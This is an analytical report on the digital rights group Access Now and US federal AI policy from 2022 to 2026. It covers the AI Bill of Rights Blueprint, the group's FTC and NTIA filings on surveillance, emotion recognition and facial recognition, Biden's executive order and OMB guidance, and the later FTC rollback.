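# Access Now on US AI policy: the AI Bill of Rights, the Biden executive order and the federal rollback

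## What was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and what did Access Now make of it?

Access Now is an international organization that campaigns for digital rights, such as privacy and free expression online. It began after Iran's crackdown following the 2009 election, according to *Access*, Idealist's profile of the group. Access Now runs a 24-hour security helpline for people at risk, makes grants, intervenes in court cases, lobbies governments and hosts a conference called RightsCon. It has staff in fifteen cities, including Washington. The Washington team followed federal AI policy from the principles the White House published in October 2022, through President Biden's executive order a year later, to the reversal that began in January 2025.

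Two people spoke for that team on AI. Willmary Escoto, a lawyer who came from the National Hispanic Media Coalition, was U.S. Data Protection Lead in 2022 and later U.S. Policy Counsel. She focused on algorithmic bias and its effects on marginalized communities, according to Access Now's *Willmary Escoto, Esquire (Archived Bio)*, and her comments on the Blueprint reflect that focus. Michael De Dora joined as a senior campaigner in September 2022, weeks before the Blueprint came out. He had led advocacy toward the US government at the Committee to Protect Journalists, and Access Now's *Michael De Dora* gives his title as U.S. Policy and Advocacy Manager.

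### The White House document

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a 73-page white paper by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Work on it started in October 2021, when OSTP's Eric Lander and Alondra Nelson called in an op-ed for a "bill of rights" against powerful new technologies, as IAPP's *White House issues RFI on AI-based technologies* (2021) reported. OSTP then spent a year consulting. According to the appendix of its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), the office co-hosted six panel discussions, opened an email address for comments, met privately with companies and advocates, and issued a request for comment on biometric technologies, which identify or assess people from bodily traits. That request drew 130 written responses, and two listening sessions on the same subject drew more than 300 people.

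OSTP released the result on October 4, 2022. Its scope is wider than AI in the usual sense. It covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, because, as OSTP argued, fairly simple software can do the same damage as a sophisticated model. For each of its five principles OSTP gave real cases of what goes wrong:

- People should have safe and effective systems, which developers test before release, monitor afterwards and withdraw if need be. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a model for predicting sepsis. An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alerts.
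- People should not face algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified different treatment, or unequal effects, tied to a trait such as race or disability. One hiring tool learned from a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's."
- People should have data privacy, with built-in limits on collection and a say in how others use their data. A local housing authority put facial recognition at the entrances of a housing complex to help the police, and footage of residents and visitors alike went to the local department.
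- People should get notice and explanation when a system affects them. A lawyer could not discover why an older client with disabilities had lost home care paid for by Medicaid, until a witness in court disclosed that the state had adopted a new eligibility algorithm.
- People should have a human alternative: a way to opt out where appropriate, and a person who can fix mistakes. A hospital's software mixed up a patient's medication history with her dog's. Doctors were afraid to override it, and she went without pain relief.

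The Blueprint takes its name from the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, which courts enforce, but nobody can enforce the Blueprint itself. Its second page carries a disclaimer that it is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy." It requires nothing of companies or agencies, creates no right that a person could enforce in court, and does not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement and intelligence work. OSTP wrote that some of the protections already existed in law and that others would need new laws or policies.

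Three OSTP officials, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, presented the Blueprint at its launch as a document for others to use: project managers could treat it as a checklist when developing AI products, parents could draw on it for questions to ask schools, and policymakers could write it into law. The administration announced agency actions the same day, which the three officials called "only a down payment." The Columbian's *White House unveils artificial intelligence bill of rights* reported near the top that the Blueprint set out no specific enforcement actions.

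### From principle to statute

A rule is binding when someone must follow it, whether because of a statute, a regulation or a mandatory directive to agencies. US AI policies fall into roughly four groups by how binding they are, and OSTP's examples of good practice include one from each.

Voluntary principles, including the Blueprint, are the weakest. A company that ignores the Blueprint may suffer some embarrassment but no other consequence. Congress ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write a framework for managing AI risk, but organizations' use of it is also voluntary.

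A directive to agencies is stronger, though it applies mainly to the government's own conduct. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 requires certain federal agencies to follow nine principles when they use AI for purposes other than national security or defense. Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to manage their AI, work similarly. A president can put such directives in place quickly and without Congress, and the next president can undo them just as quickly.

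Regulations can bind private companies. An agency writes them under powers Congress has given it, and normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it adopts or repeals one. Under the risk-based pricing rule, for instance, a lender must either give borrowers their credit score or tell them when information in their credit report has led to worse terms.

Statutes are the hardest to obtain and to remove, since a legislature has to vote each time. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who denies a consumer credit based on a credit report to send a notice with the reasons. Some statutes also let the person harmed enforce them. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an individual can sue a federal agency that mishandles their records, and a court can order a correction or, in some cases, award damages. States also pass statutes, such as the Illinois law that forbids private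 companies from collecting a person's biometric data without written notice.

The same sentence, such as "tell people when an algorithm has turned them down," could appear at any of these levels. The level determines who has to obey it, who can complain when they don't, and how easily a later government can remove it.

### Access Now's statement of October 6, 2022

Access Now published its response two days after the launch, without coalition partners. In the headline, it applauded the Blueprint and said "more safeguards" were needed, which is a fair summary of the response.

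Escoto, who had attended the launch, said in Access Now's statement that the Blueprint "could have a monumental impact" on the civil liberties of Black and Latinx people. She welcomed its emphasis on data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose, and noted that Access Now had long argued for it. She also credited the Blueprint with naming and addressing the harms of "so-called emotion recognition," software that claims to infer feelings or character from faces, voices or other bodily signals. She said that systems built to exploit private thoughts and feelings rest on "scientifically shaky assumptions" and are among the greatest threats to the government's hope of winning public trust in AI.

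Access Now criticized the Blueprint for failing to address discrimination by AI systems against non-citizens and people who are migrating, displaced or seeking asylum, who it said face "algorithmic exclusion and vilification." It wanted this "immediately rectified." Escoto called the omission conspicuous.

The rest of the statement listed the five principles, pointed readers to the fact sheet on agency actions and described Access Now's part in the consultation.

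The text supports Access Now's praise for the Blueprint's data minimization rule, which is about as complete as one in a non-binding paper could be. OSTP asked that systems collect only data "strictly necessary for the specific context," and that collectors set narrow goals in advance and delete data as soon as possible.

Access Now read the Blueprint generously on emotion recognition, a term that appears nowhere in the document. The closest passage concerns schools, where audio systems monitor students for "stress indicators" as a warning of violence and exam software uses biometric markers to detect cheating. OSTP warned that such tools could limit students' freedom to express a range of emotions. The concern is recognizably the same, but OSTP applied it to particular products in particular schools and did not name or reject emotion recognition as a category.

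The statement does not object to the Blueprint's non-binding status, an issue that would later dominate Access Now's work in Washington. It uses "more safeguards" to mean coverage for more people, and does not discuss whether anyone would have to obey the safeguards.

### Did the Blueprint leave migrants out?

The Blueprint mostly left out people outside the United States, though more by not mentioning them than by excluding them. OSTP wrote throughout of "the American public" and "the American people" and defined neither phrase. Other wording was broader. The foreword refers to a society that protects "all people," and Nelson and colleagues offered the five protections to "everyone in America." Access Now also paraphrased them as protections for everyone in the U.S. On that reading, an undocumented worker in Texas has the same claim as a citizen to an explanation of a hiring algorithm's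 decision, but an asylum seeker waiting across the border probably has no such claim.

OSTP's definition of algorithmic discrimination is more telling because it is a list. It names race, color, ethnicity, sex (including pregnancy, gender identity, intersex status and sexual orientation), religion, age, national origin, disability, veteran status and genetic information, but not citizenship or immigration status. National origin partly covers the omission, since it could apply to a system that penalizes people born in Honduras. But two people from the same Honduran town can have different legal status, and national origin would not cover a system that sorts them by status alone. The list ends with "any other classification protected by law," which helps migrants only where another law already protects them.

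OSTP's definition of equity includes a second list, of communities that have historically been denied fair treatment. The list ranges from Black, Latino and Indigenous people to people in rural areas, but it again omits migrants and refugees, unless the closing phrase about persistent poverty or inequality covers them. The omission is hard to attribute to a lack of prompting, since the National Immigration Law Center was among the organizations that answered the biometrics request.

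The Blueprint mentions border control once, as a positive example. OSTP wrote that where automated identity checks govern entry to the country, a person supervises the machines and can help travelers. Travelers wrongly flagged by such a system might disagree that it works well.

The passages on security probably matter more to migrants than either list. OSTP wrote that national security activities, including "certain law enforcement and homeland security activities," call for alternative safeguards under existing policies. The Blueprint could inform those policies "where feasible," it said. It also accepted that police might need to withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. The Department of Homeland Security runs border control and immigration enforcement, so even if OSTP had added immigration status to its definition, many of the systems migrants encounter could still have fallen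 outside the principles. Access Now's statement did not mention this.

### Access Now's part in the consultation

Access Now said it had engaged with OSTP throughout the year, through listening sessions, requests for comments and private meetings on the harms of emotion recognition. The Blueprint's appendix confirms part of this, listing Access Now among those who answered the request on biometric technologies.

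In its Federal Register notice for that request, OSTP observed that public attention had gone largely to facial recognition used to identify people, while a growing number of fields were using biometric data to infer "emotion, disposition, character, or intent." Responses were due by January 15, 2022. Slightly more than a third came from businesses and 29 percent from advocacy groups and foundations, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. govt gets an earful on biometric data policy*. In EPIC (2022), the Electronic Privacy Information Center shared Access Now's dislike of emotion recognition and told OSTP that no safeguard could justify or mitigate the risks of such systems. Temple Law School (2022) urged binding regulation in place of the ethical principles that industry had long preferred, but OSTP published a set of principles nine months later.

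The private meetings are harder to confirm. Access Now is not on OSTP's separate list of companies and civil society groups it had met, which names Google, Meta, Microsoft, the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, among others. But OSTP introduced the list with the word "included", so it may well be incomplete, and the appendix does not name those who attended the listening sessions. None of this contradicts Access Now's account. It is unclear how far Access Now's arguments shaped the text, but the absence of the term "emotion recognition" is evidence against a large influence.

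### What other civil rights groups said

Most organizations, including those in industry, welcomed the Blueprint. In *What They Are Saying* (2022), the White House's collection of reactions, a software trade association was pleased with the Blueprint's attention to safety and discrimination, and Consumer Reports called the document "a critical first step."

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also commended the Blueprint. ReNika Moore, who directed its Racial Justice Program, said in the ACLU's comment that the administration should use every means it had to enforce the rights, and that there should be "no loopholes or carve-outs" for law enforcement or national security, where the harms are more common and more severe for marginalized groups. Maya Wiley, president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organizations, was milder.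 She said in *AI Bill of Rights Blueprint Can Protect Individuals from Bias and Discrimination* that success would depend on how federal, state and local governments put the proposals into practice.

Of the three groups, only Access Now mentioned migrants, asylum seekers and non-citizens, or emotion recognition. The ACLU, however, had found the clause most likely to hurt the people Access Now was worried about. The ACLU's two demands, for enforcement and for no exemptions, reappeared in a coalition letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, CDT (2023), which asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on the whole federal government, including police and national security agencies.

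## What did Access Now ask federal agencies to do?

Access Now asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for "binding" rules in 26 pages of comments filed on November 21, 2022 (Access Now, 2022). It had not objected to the Blueprint's non-binding status in October. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can write rules that companies must follow. On March 6, 2023, Access Now filed shorter comments (Access Now, 2023) with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy and could only make recommendations. Escoto signed both filings for Access Now alone.

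### Data rules for companies

In August 2022 the FTC issued a request for comment on "commercial surveillance," its term for the way companies gather and exploit people's data. This was the earliest stage of rulemaking. *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking* quotes the agency as "beginning to consider the potential need for rules." The FTC added that the comments might inform its enforcement work, or Congress, even if it never adopted a rule.

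Access Now responded by proposing something close to a complete privacy law, modeled largely on Europe's. Companies would have to follow eight principles: process data fairly and lawfully, use it only for a stated purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, keep it accurate, delete it when the purpose ends, respect people's rights over it, secure it, and send it only to countries with adequate protection.

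Access Now also wanted companies to identify an accepted legal basis before using someone's data, usually a contract, a legal obligation or consent. A pre-ticked box would not count as consent, and a company could not refuse service to someone who withheld data it did not strictly need. Individuals would get seven rights: to see their data, correct it, erase it, move it to another service, object to its use, receive clear information about it, and learn the logic behind an automated decision.

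To show how the limits would work, Access Now gave the example of a woman who gives her insurer data for a contract. The insurer could not pass the data to another company, or use it to send her advertisements, without asking her again. More generally, however, Access Now accepted that companies might use data for targeted ads for a brief period, provided they then deleted it.

The FTC was poorly suited to grant all these requests. It can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but the law defines unfairness narrowly. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* sets out the test: a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Access Now wrote a great deal about injury but did not work through the rest of the test.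 The test might well support a limit on hoarding data, since people cannot avoid a breach at a company they have never heard of. A right to move one's data between platforms is harder to base on a ban on unfair practices and probably needs legislation from Congress.

### How a deletion order works

Access Now also asked the FTC to prioritize cases against facial recognition vendors. Its main example was Clearview AI, which copied billions of photos from websites without the knowledge of the people in them and built a face-matching algorithm. Access Now urged the FTC to adopt the view of the European Data Protection Board, a body of EU privacy regulators, that posting a photo publicly does not make public the biometric data software can extract from it.

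The ACLU had already sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The settlement barred the company from selling its face database to most US businesses, but Access Now pointed out that Clearview could still sell them its algorithm.

A company that gathers data unlawfully can train a model on it, then delete the data and keep the model, which may be more valuable. The FTC's deletion orders are meant to prevent this by requiring the company to destroy both. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction.

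For example, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had switched on face recognition automatically, misled users about their ability to control it, and broken a promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, according to *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Biometric Information, Signaling a New Enforcement Priority*. These were mostly charges of deception, so the FTC did not need to show that face recognition was itself unlawful. Under a January 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the improperly obtained data and, in the words Access Now quoted, "any models or algorithms developed, in whole or in part" with it.

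The FTC had first used the approach in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, for harvesting Facebook users' data. In March 2022 the agency used it against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose healthy-eating app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million.

Access Now wanted deletion to become the standard penalty for deceptive data practices. The FTC had its own reason to favor deletion after *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court held that the commission could not use its usual route to court to recover money for consumers. The FTC under Biden then signaled that it would rely more on deletion, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). But each order binds only the company that signs it, and comes only after the harm has occurred. Someone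 also has to work out which models were built with the tainted data.

### Why "consumer" is too narrow, and what audits can show

NTIA wanted comments for a report on how commercial data practices can harm marginalized communities. Access Now first objected to the agency's term "consumer privacy." It argued that people who use social media usually pay nothing and may not be consumers in the traditional sense. Data brokers also build and sell profiles of people who have never dealt with them, and some harms, such as the manipulation of democratic debate, affect society as a whole. Access Now proposed protecting "all people in the U.S." instead, which would also cover the non-citizens it thought the Blueprint had neglected.

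Access Now also recommended that NTIA treat all personal information as sensitive, because a narrower definition would leave gaps. It gave this recommendation one sentence, but its FTC filing contains a better argument for it. Mobilewalla had collected location data, device identifiers and browsing histories from more than 16,000 devices at Black Lives Matter protests, and used them to predict the owners' race, age and gender. Because none of the raw data recorded anyone's race, a law that protected only a list of sensitive facts could fail to cover the collection at all.

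In the same FTC filing, though, Access Now had asked for a definition of sensitive data that included genetic data, biometric data and communications, with stronger protection for more sensitive categories. That is hard to reconcile with its position four months later that all data should be treated as sensitive. Treating all data as sensitive would either require the same safeguards for a shopping list as for a genome, or still require categories to decide which data gets more protection.

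NTIA had asked what audits and transparency reports can achieve. In a transparency report, a company discloses information such as how often governments demand its users' data. Access Now had pressed companies to publish these reports for over a decade and credited the reports with improving public knowledge of surveillance. But they are typically voluntary, so a company can leave out embarrassing information. Google's report gives figures on government requests but, in Access Now's view, does nothing about the practices that make those requests possible. Growth in the number of companies publishing reports had also been slowing since 2013.

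Outside audits are more independent than a company's review of itself, and usually more rigorous. Facebook's civil rights audit found the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal," a criticism Facebook was unlikely to make of itself. But an audit covers one point in time, so a company can pass and later fall out of compliance. An auditor who checks only legal requirements may also miss risks the law does not yet cover. Access Now did not claim that auditors could force a company to fix the problems they find.

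Auditing for bias can conflict with data minimization. To learn whether a system treats Black and white applicants differently, an auditor generally needs to know each applicant's race, but data minimization discourages companies from collecting that information. Participants discussed this conflict at NTIA's *Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights Discussion Roundtables* (2024). Access Now had asked that audits reduce the risk of re-identifying people, but did not say where auditors should get their data.

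Access Now concluded that industry codes of conduct could not substitute for regulation and enforcement. It said codes can set standards and bring companies and critics together. But they lack the force of law, so a company may put its business interests first, and firms with a stake in the outcome can influence the wording.

### The case for banning emotion recognition

Access Now thought no safeguard would be enough for some technologies, including emotion recognition. It argued against emotion recognition in similar words in both filings, starting with the science. Many face-based systems are based on the assumption that everyone expresses emotion in the same way, which comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of universal basic emotions. Access Now's best evidence against this assumption was a 2019 review of attempts to infer emotion from facial movements, in which Lisa Feldman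 Barrett and colleagues concluded that the science was "ill-equipped to support" what technology companies were trying to do. Access Now added that people often mask their feelings, that University of Glasgow researchers had found that culture shapes how people perceive emotion, and that Ekman himself had called most of the emotion recognition technology he was seeing "pseudoscience."

Another, much weaker item is a browser game built by Cambridge researchers, in which players pull faces for a webcam and software tries to identify six emotions. Access Now called the game a study and quoted a description of its readings as "far from accurate," but the quote came from a news article in The Verge. A game with posed faces can show people that the software fails, but it is not much use for measuring how often.

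Nearly all of this evidence is about faces. Access Now extended its conclusion to voices. It cited a Spotify patent for inferring a listener's emotional state from speech, but offered no comparable research on voice analysis.

Access Now also argued that emotion recognition systems' errors differ by race. It cited a 2019 article by Lauren Rhue, which reported that the systems assigned more negative emotions to Black men's faces than to white men's. According to Access Now, the systems rated Black men as angrier whatever their expression. The filing did not include how many faces Rhue used or how large the gap was, so an FTC lawyer reading it could not tell whether the bias would change many decisions or only a few.

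Access Now worried especially about schools, where Black students already receive more suspensions than white students, often for the same behavior. It cited a 2020 study by Amy Halberstadt and colleagues, which found that prospective teachers were more likely to mistakenly see anger in Black children's faces than in white children's. Access Now argued that biased software could magnify that inequality.

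The same study can support the opposite conclusion. If teachers also misread Black children, banning the software leaves the judgment to biased people. Someone who favors regulated use could argue that a company should be allowed to sell such a tool only if it proves that the tool does better than people for each racial group and each use. Access Now came near this position when it complained that no robust process existed to validate vendors' claims. Few products would pass on the evidence it cited, but that supports a strict test rather than a ban.

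The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position. They wanted the law to prohibit using AI to infer emotions, except in "certain well-specified use-cases" for health or research. Access Now rejected the health exception, arguing that a technology with flawed scientific premises does not belong in such a sensitive field. This is a good objection while the premises are flawed, but Access Now would need a different one if a clinical trial showed that a tool could detect distress in patients who cannot speak.

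Access Now argued that emotion recognition intrudes even when it works. It appealed to freedom of thought, which it said includes the rights to keep thoughts private, not to have them manipulated and not to be penalized for them. A more accurate system would violate the privacy of thought more thoroughly. Inaccurate readings also do harm. If police software flags a protester as aggressive and officers arrest them before any crime, the protester loses their freedom whether or not the software was right.

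This is the part of the argument that could justify a permanent ban, because better engineering would not resolve it. It is strongest where people have no choice, such as at a protest, in a job interview or at school. Access Now's complaint that companies often use the technology without people's consent or knowledge does not apply to a patient who asks for the tool.

Access Now's request to the FTC was less sweeping than the argument leading up to it. Its recommendations said that some technologies "must be banned outright" and gave two examples, automated gender recognition and AI that claims to detect sexual orientation. The recommendations did not name emotion recognition. In its NTIA filing, Access Now discussed emotion recognition at length and then wrote that prohibition was "the only option" for technologies that threaten the essence of people's rights.

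Automated gender recognition infers a person's gender from information such as their legal name or facial bone structure, and often allows only two answers. Access Now argued that more diverse training data could not fix the technology, because the aim of inferring gender is itself incompatible with human rights. A camera cannot check a person's gender identity, so a transgender traveler could face questioning at an airport because the software's result did not match their passport. A repressive government could also search security footage for people it believed to be LGBT+.

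### Face searches in Detroit

The other ban Access Now sought was on remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance from traits such as their face or gait. It took this position as part of a coalition, whose open letter of June 2021 was eventually signed by 193 organizations from 63 countries. The letter demanded a ban on uses in publicly accessible spaces that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. Access Now separately asked the FTC to prohibit such uses in places including parks, schools, workplaces, stadiums and housing developments. It accepted that the technology could become more accurate, but said this would only make it better at surveillance.

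As one example, Access Now quoted a July 2021 article in Bridge Detroit, a local news outlet, which reported that Detroit police had used facial recognition in 69 searches to identify 68 Black suspects and one white suspect. Access Now said the city is more than 80 percent Black. If the searches took place in 2021, as Access Now said, the July article could cover little more than half the year.

Sixty-eight out of 69 is 98.6 percent. If suspects had been drawn at random from a city exactly 80 percent Black, about 55 would have been Black, and the chance of getting 68 or more would be roughly four in a million. Relative to population, Black residents were the subject of a search 17 times as often as everyone else (68 ÷ 80, against 1 ÷ 20). That ratio depends heavily on the single white suspect, and would fall to about eight if two suspects were not Black.

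So chance is a poor explanation for the disparity, but the figure doesn't show what caused it. Police search for suspects in crimes where they have an image of a face, so the proper comparison is with all the suspects in such cases, not with residents in general. The disparity could come from where cameras are, which crimes the police investigate this way, who committed them, or whom officers chose to suspect. The count also doesn't measure accuracy, since software that was always right or always wrong could produce 68 out of 69. For evidence of errors, Access Now relied on the cases of three Black men in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after flawed face matches.

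Later evidence from a private company is more useful on that point. The FTC said that the facial recognition system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid produced more false positives in plurality-Black and Asian communities, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. That finding concerns mistakes as well as who gets searched. The case also shows regulation working without a general ban, although the FTC acted only after the errors had affected Rite Aid's customers.

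In September 2026, some members of Congress revived a bill that would stop federal use of biometric systems unless Congress explicitly authorizes it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). In 2022, Access Now thought a pause could give time to gather evidence, but expected the evidence to confirm that a permanent ban was necessary.

### What became of the two proceedings

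The FTC once seemed close to proposing its surveillance rule. Two people familiar with the plans expected a proposal within months, with an emphasis on data security and data minimization, according to The Record's *FTC commercial surveillance rules could arrive within months, sources say*. That would have met one of Access Now's main requests. But the FTC's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed the rule as only "potential," and the corresponding list in its *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published that August, omits it. The omission is not a formal withdrawal, but the commission's intentions are fairly clear. Its consumer protection director said in January 2026 that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in its rulemaking, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids' Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026).

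Access Now temporarily got something closer to what it wanted on biometrics. In May 2023 the FTC adopted a policy statement explaining how it would apply existing law to biometric technologies. According to Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies*, the statement covered products that merely "purport to use" biometric information. That wording could include software that claims to read emotions. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), the FTC said it was rescinding the policy. It argued that the 2023 policy went beyond existing law and discouraged innovation, because companies feared accusations that their technology had a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group without any intent to discriminate.

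On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims at all, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC said it had no legal authority to bring them and that the threat of such claims pushes businesses into racial balancing. This removes much of the legal use of the evidence on unequal errors. If a vendor's software reads Black men as angrier and nobody intended it to, the FTC will not treat the disparity as discrimination. It could still sue a vendor that lied about the software's accuracy. It may also keep using deletion orders. In April 2026, Privacy + Security Academy thought it unclear whether the current commission would do so, but called the orders a powerful tool to give up.

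In May 2024, sixteen months after its request for comment, NTIA was still preparing its report and holding roundtables for it. It is unclear whether the agency ever published the report.

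## Did Biden's executive order make the protections binding?

Executive Order 14110 made some of the Blueprint's protections binding on federal agencies. Eight weeks earlier, on September 5, 2023, Access Now had signed a coalition letter asking President Biden and Vice President Harris for considerably more. The letter, published by CDT, lists 63 signatories, though one Missouri group seems to appear twice. Access Now later put the number at "over 65."

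### What the coalition wanted

The signatories asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on all AI systems that federal agencies, contractors and grantees use. They wanted no exemption for any part of the government, including law enforcement and national security. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days of the order and finish the work within a year. They would also write any new regulations needed to meet the Blueprint's goals. The signatories also wanted data minimization standards for federal agencies and support for a federal privacy law.

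They wrote that they "would not consider it sufficient to merely include" the Blueprint in OMB's coming guidance on AI. Nine of the groups, not including Access Now, had taken the same position a month earlier in Center for American Progress (2023). The nine thought an executive order should first make the five principles mandatory, and OMB should then write detailed instructions for each.

The nine groups mainly argued that the federal government could change what companies build for everyone else by setting conditions on its own purchases, because it is the country's largest employer and one of its largest buyers of technology. Conditions on grants would reach further, for instance to a local police department that buys an automated system with federal money.

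The US Chamber of Commerce objected that the requirements were too burdensome and difficult to enforce without implementation guidance, according to Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023). Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber's technology center added that a binding Blueprint would not help US competitiveness and would contradict what the White House had said when it launched the document.

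The coalition answered the complaint about guidance well, since it wanted OMB to provide that guidance. The complaint about inconsistency is also weak, because OSTP itself had expected some of the protections to need new laws or policies. On competitiveness, the coalition mostly rejected the premise, arguing that biased systems are "broken and not fit for purpose," so the government loses nothing by refusing to buy them. That argument is persuasive for a tool that wrongly denies people benefits. It doesn't address what compliance would cost a small supplier whose tool works well, and neither side estimated that cost.

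Some members of Congress, including Representative Yvette Clarke, then urged Biden to make the five principles binding on agencies, according to the Office of Senator Markey.

### What Biden ordered

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on October 30, refers to the Blueprint twice. The first time, it only lists the Blueprint among steps the administration had already taken. The second time, it gives OMB 150 days to issue guidance that includes "required minimum risk-management practices" for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, OMB had to include six practices derived from the Blueprint and the federal standards agency's risk framework: consulting the public, assessing data quality, mitigating discrimination, giving notice, monitoring systems in use, and offering human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions.

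This is very close to the compromise the coalition had rejected. Biden put only part of the Blueprint into OMB's guidance. The six practices correspond to four of the five principles but leave out data privacy, since checking the quality of data doesn't limit how much of it an agency holds. However, agencies would have to follow the practices, whereas the Blueprint was voluntary.

Biden also assigned civil rights work to several departments. The attorney general had to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws against AI discrimination, and had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including bail, sentencing, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for automated systems in the benefit programs that states and localities run, covering notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human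 reviewer. Other departments had to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors and on tenant screening. Most of this work would explain or enforce existing law without creating new duties for companies.

Biden only encouraged independent regulators to act, because the order's definition of "agency" excludes them. He encouraged the FTC to consider using its rulemaking power to protect consumers and workers from AI harms. The FTC's surveillance proceeding, in which Access Now had filed comments, was still open at the time.

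The order's most direct demand on AI companies was a reporting requirement that had little to do with civil rights. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defense, and told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

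Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Software that screens résumés or calculates home care hours needs far less computing than that. The reports would also go to the government, with no requirement to publish them.

Biden barred OMB from applying its guidance to AI used as a component of a national security system, but federal law enforcement had no blanket exemption. For national security systems, he asked his advisers to propose a separate memorandum within 270 days, with safeguards for uses that may affect the rights or safety of US persons and, "in appropriate contexts," other people.

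| The coalition's demand | Met? | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint as a requirement for agencies | Partly | OMB had to set minimum practices, some of them derived from the Blueprint |
| The same for contractors | Partly | OMB had to align AI purchasing contracts with its guidance; the Labor Department had to issue guidance on contractors' hiring |
| The same for grantees | Mostly no | Two departments had to address AI in state and local benefit programs, but there was no general condition on grants |
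| No exemption for law enforcement or national security | No | A separate memorandum would cover national security systems |
| Agency plans in 90 days, full implementation in a year | No | OMB had 150 days to write its guidance |
| New regulations | Mostly no | Mainly guidance and reports, with encouragement for independent regulators to consider rules |
| Data minimization standards for agencies | No | OMB had to review agencies' handling of personal data they buy |
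| Support for a federal privacy law | Outside the order | Biden called for one when he announced the order |

The order also ends with the usual disclaimer that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. An agency that ignored the order would be disobeying the president, but a person harmed by the agency's software could not sue under it.

### Access Now's response

Access Now welcomed the order. In Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI*, Escoto said Biden and Harris had "successfully capitalized on a unique opportunity" to uphold the values in the Blueprint. The organization praised the order's provisions for assessing AI before federal agencies use it, reporting requirements for powerful models, planned guidance on labeling AI-generated content, and easier immigration for highly skilled workers.

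Access Now also mentioned that it had joined the September letter, but did not compare the order with the letter's demands. The order had failed to meet the coalition's central demand. Escoto's wording does not strictly contradict this, because an order can uphold a document's values without making the document mandatory. But the statement left out the order's exemption for national security systems and its lack of a data minimization standard.

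The statement gave the order more credit than the letter's standard allowed, though there are reasonable explanations for its warm tone. OMB did not publish its draft guidance until two days after the order, so it was still unclear how strict the minimum practices would be. Escoto also said Access Now would keep working with the administration and monitor how agencies carried out the order, and good relations make that easier.

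Access Now said one of the order's most notable features was its call on Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law, but the text contains no such call. The call probably came in the accompanying announcement, since the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, also credited Biden with it, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023). Its absence from the order makes little legal difference, because a president cannot order Congress to pass a law.

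Access Now did not repeat its 2022 complaint about the omission of migrants. The order treats immigration mostly as a way to attract AI experts. Access Now praised that part without asking what protection other migrants would have from the government's AI.

Access Now was firmer with Congress. It said lawmakers had to turn the order's principles into law for the order to succeed, strictly regulate high-risk AI, and prohibit certain uses of facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition, none of which Biden had banned. De Dora called the order "a true step forward" but said it was now up to Congress to build a broader policy based on human rights. Public Citizen, which had also signed the September letter, was a little cooler. Its president called the order "only a first step," according to Progressive Hub's *Only a First Step*.

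### How OMB turned the order into rules

OMB issued its final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the last day of Biden's 150-day deadline. In the memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days and publish a compliance plan within 180. Unlike the order, the memorandum also covered the FTC and other independent regulators when they used AI themselves.

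Two statutes supported the memorandum alongside the order. One, the AI in Government Act of 2020, requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and to update it periodically. The statutes gave M-24-10 a firmer legal basis than the Blueprint had. But Congress had left most of the content to OMB, so a later director could rewrite the safeguards without Congress's approval.

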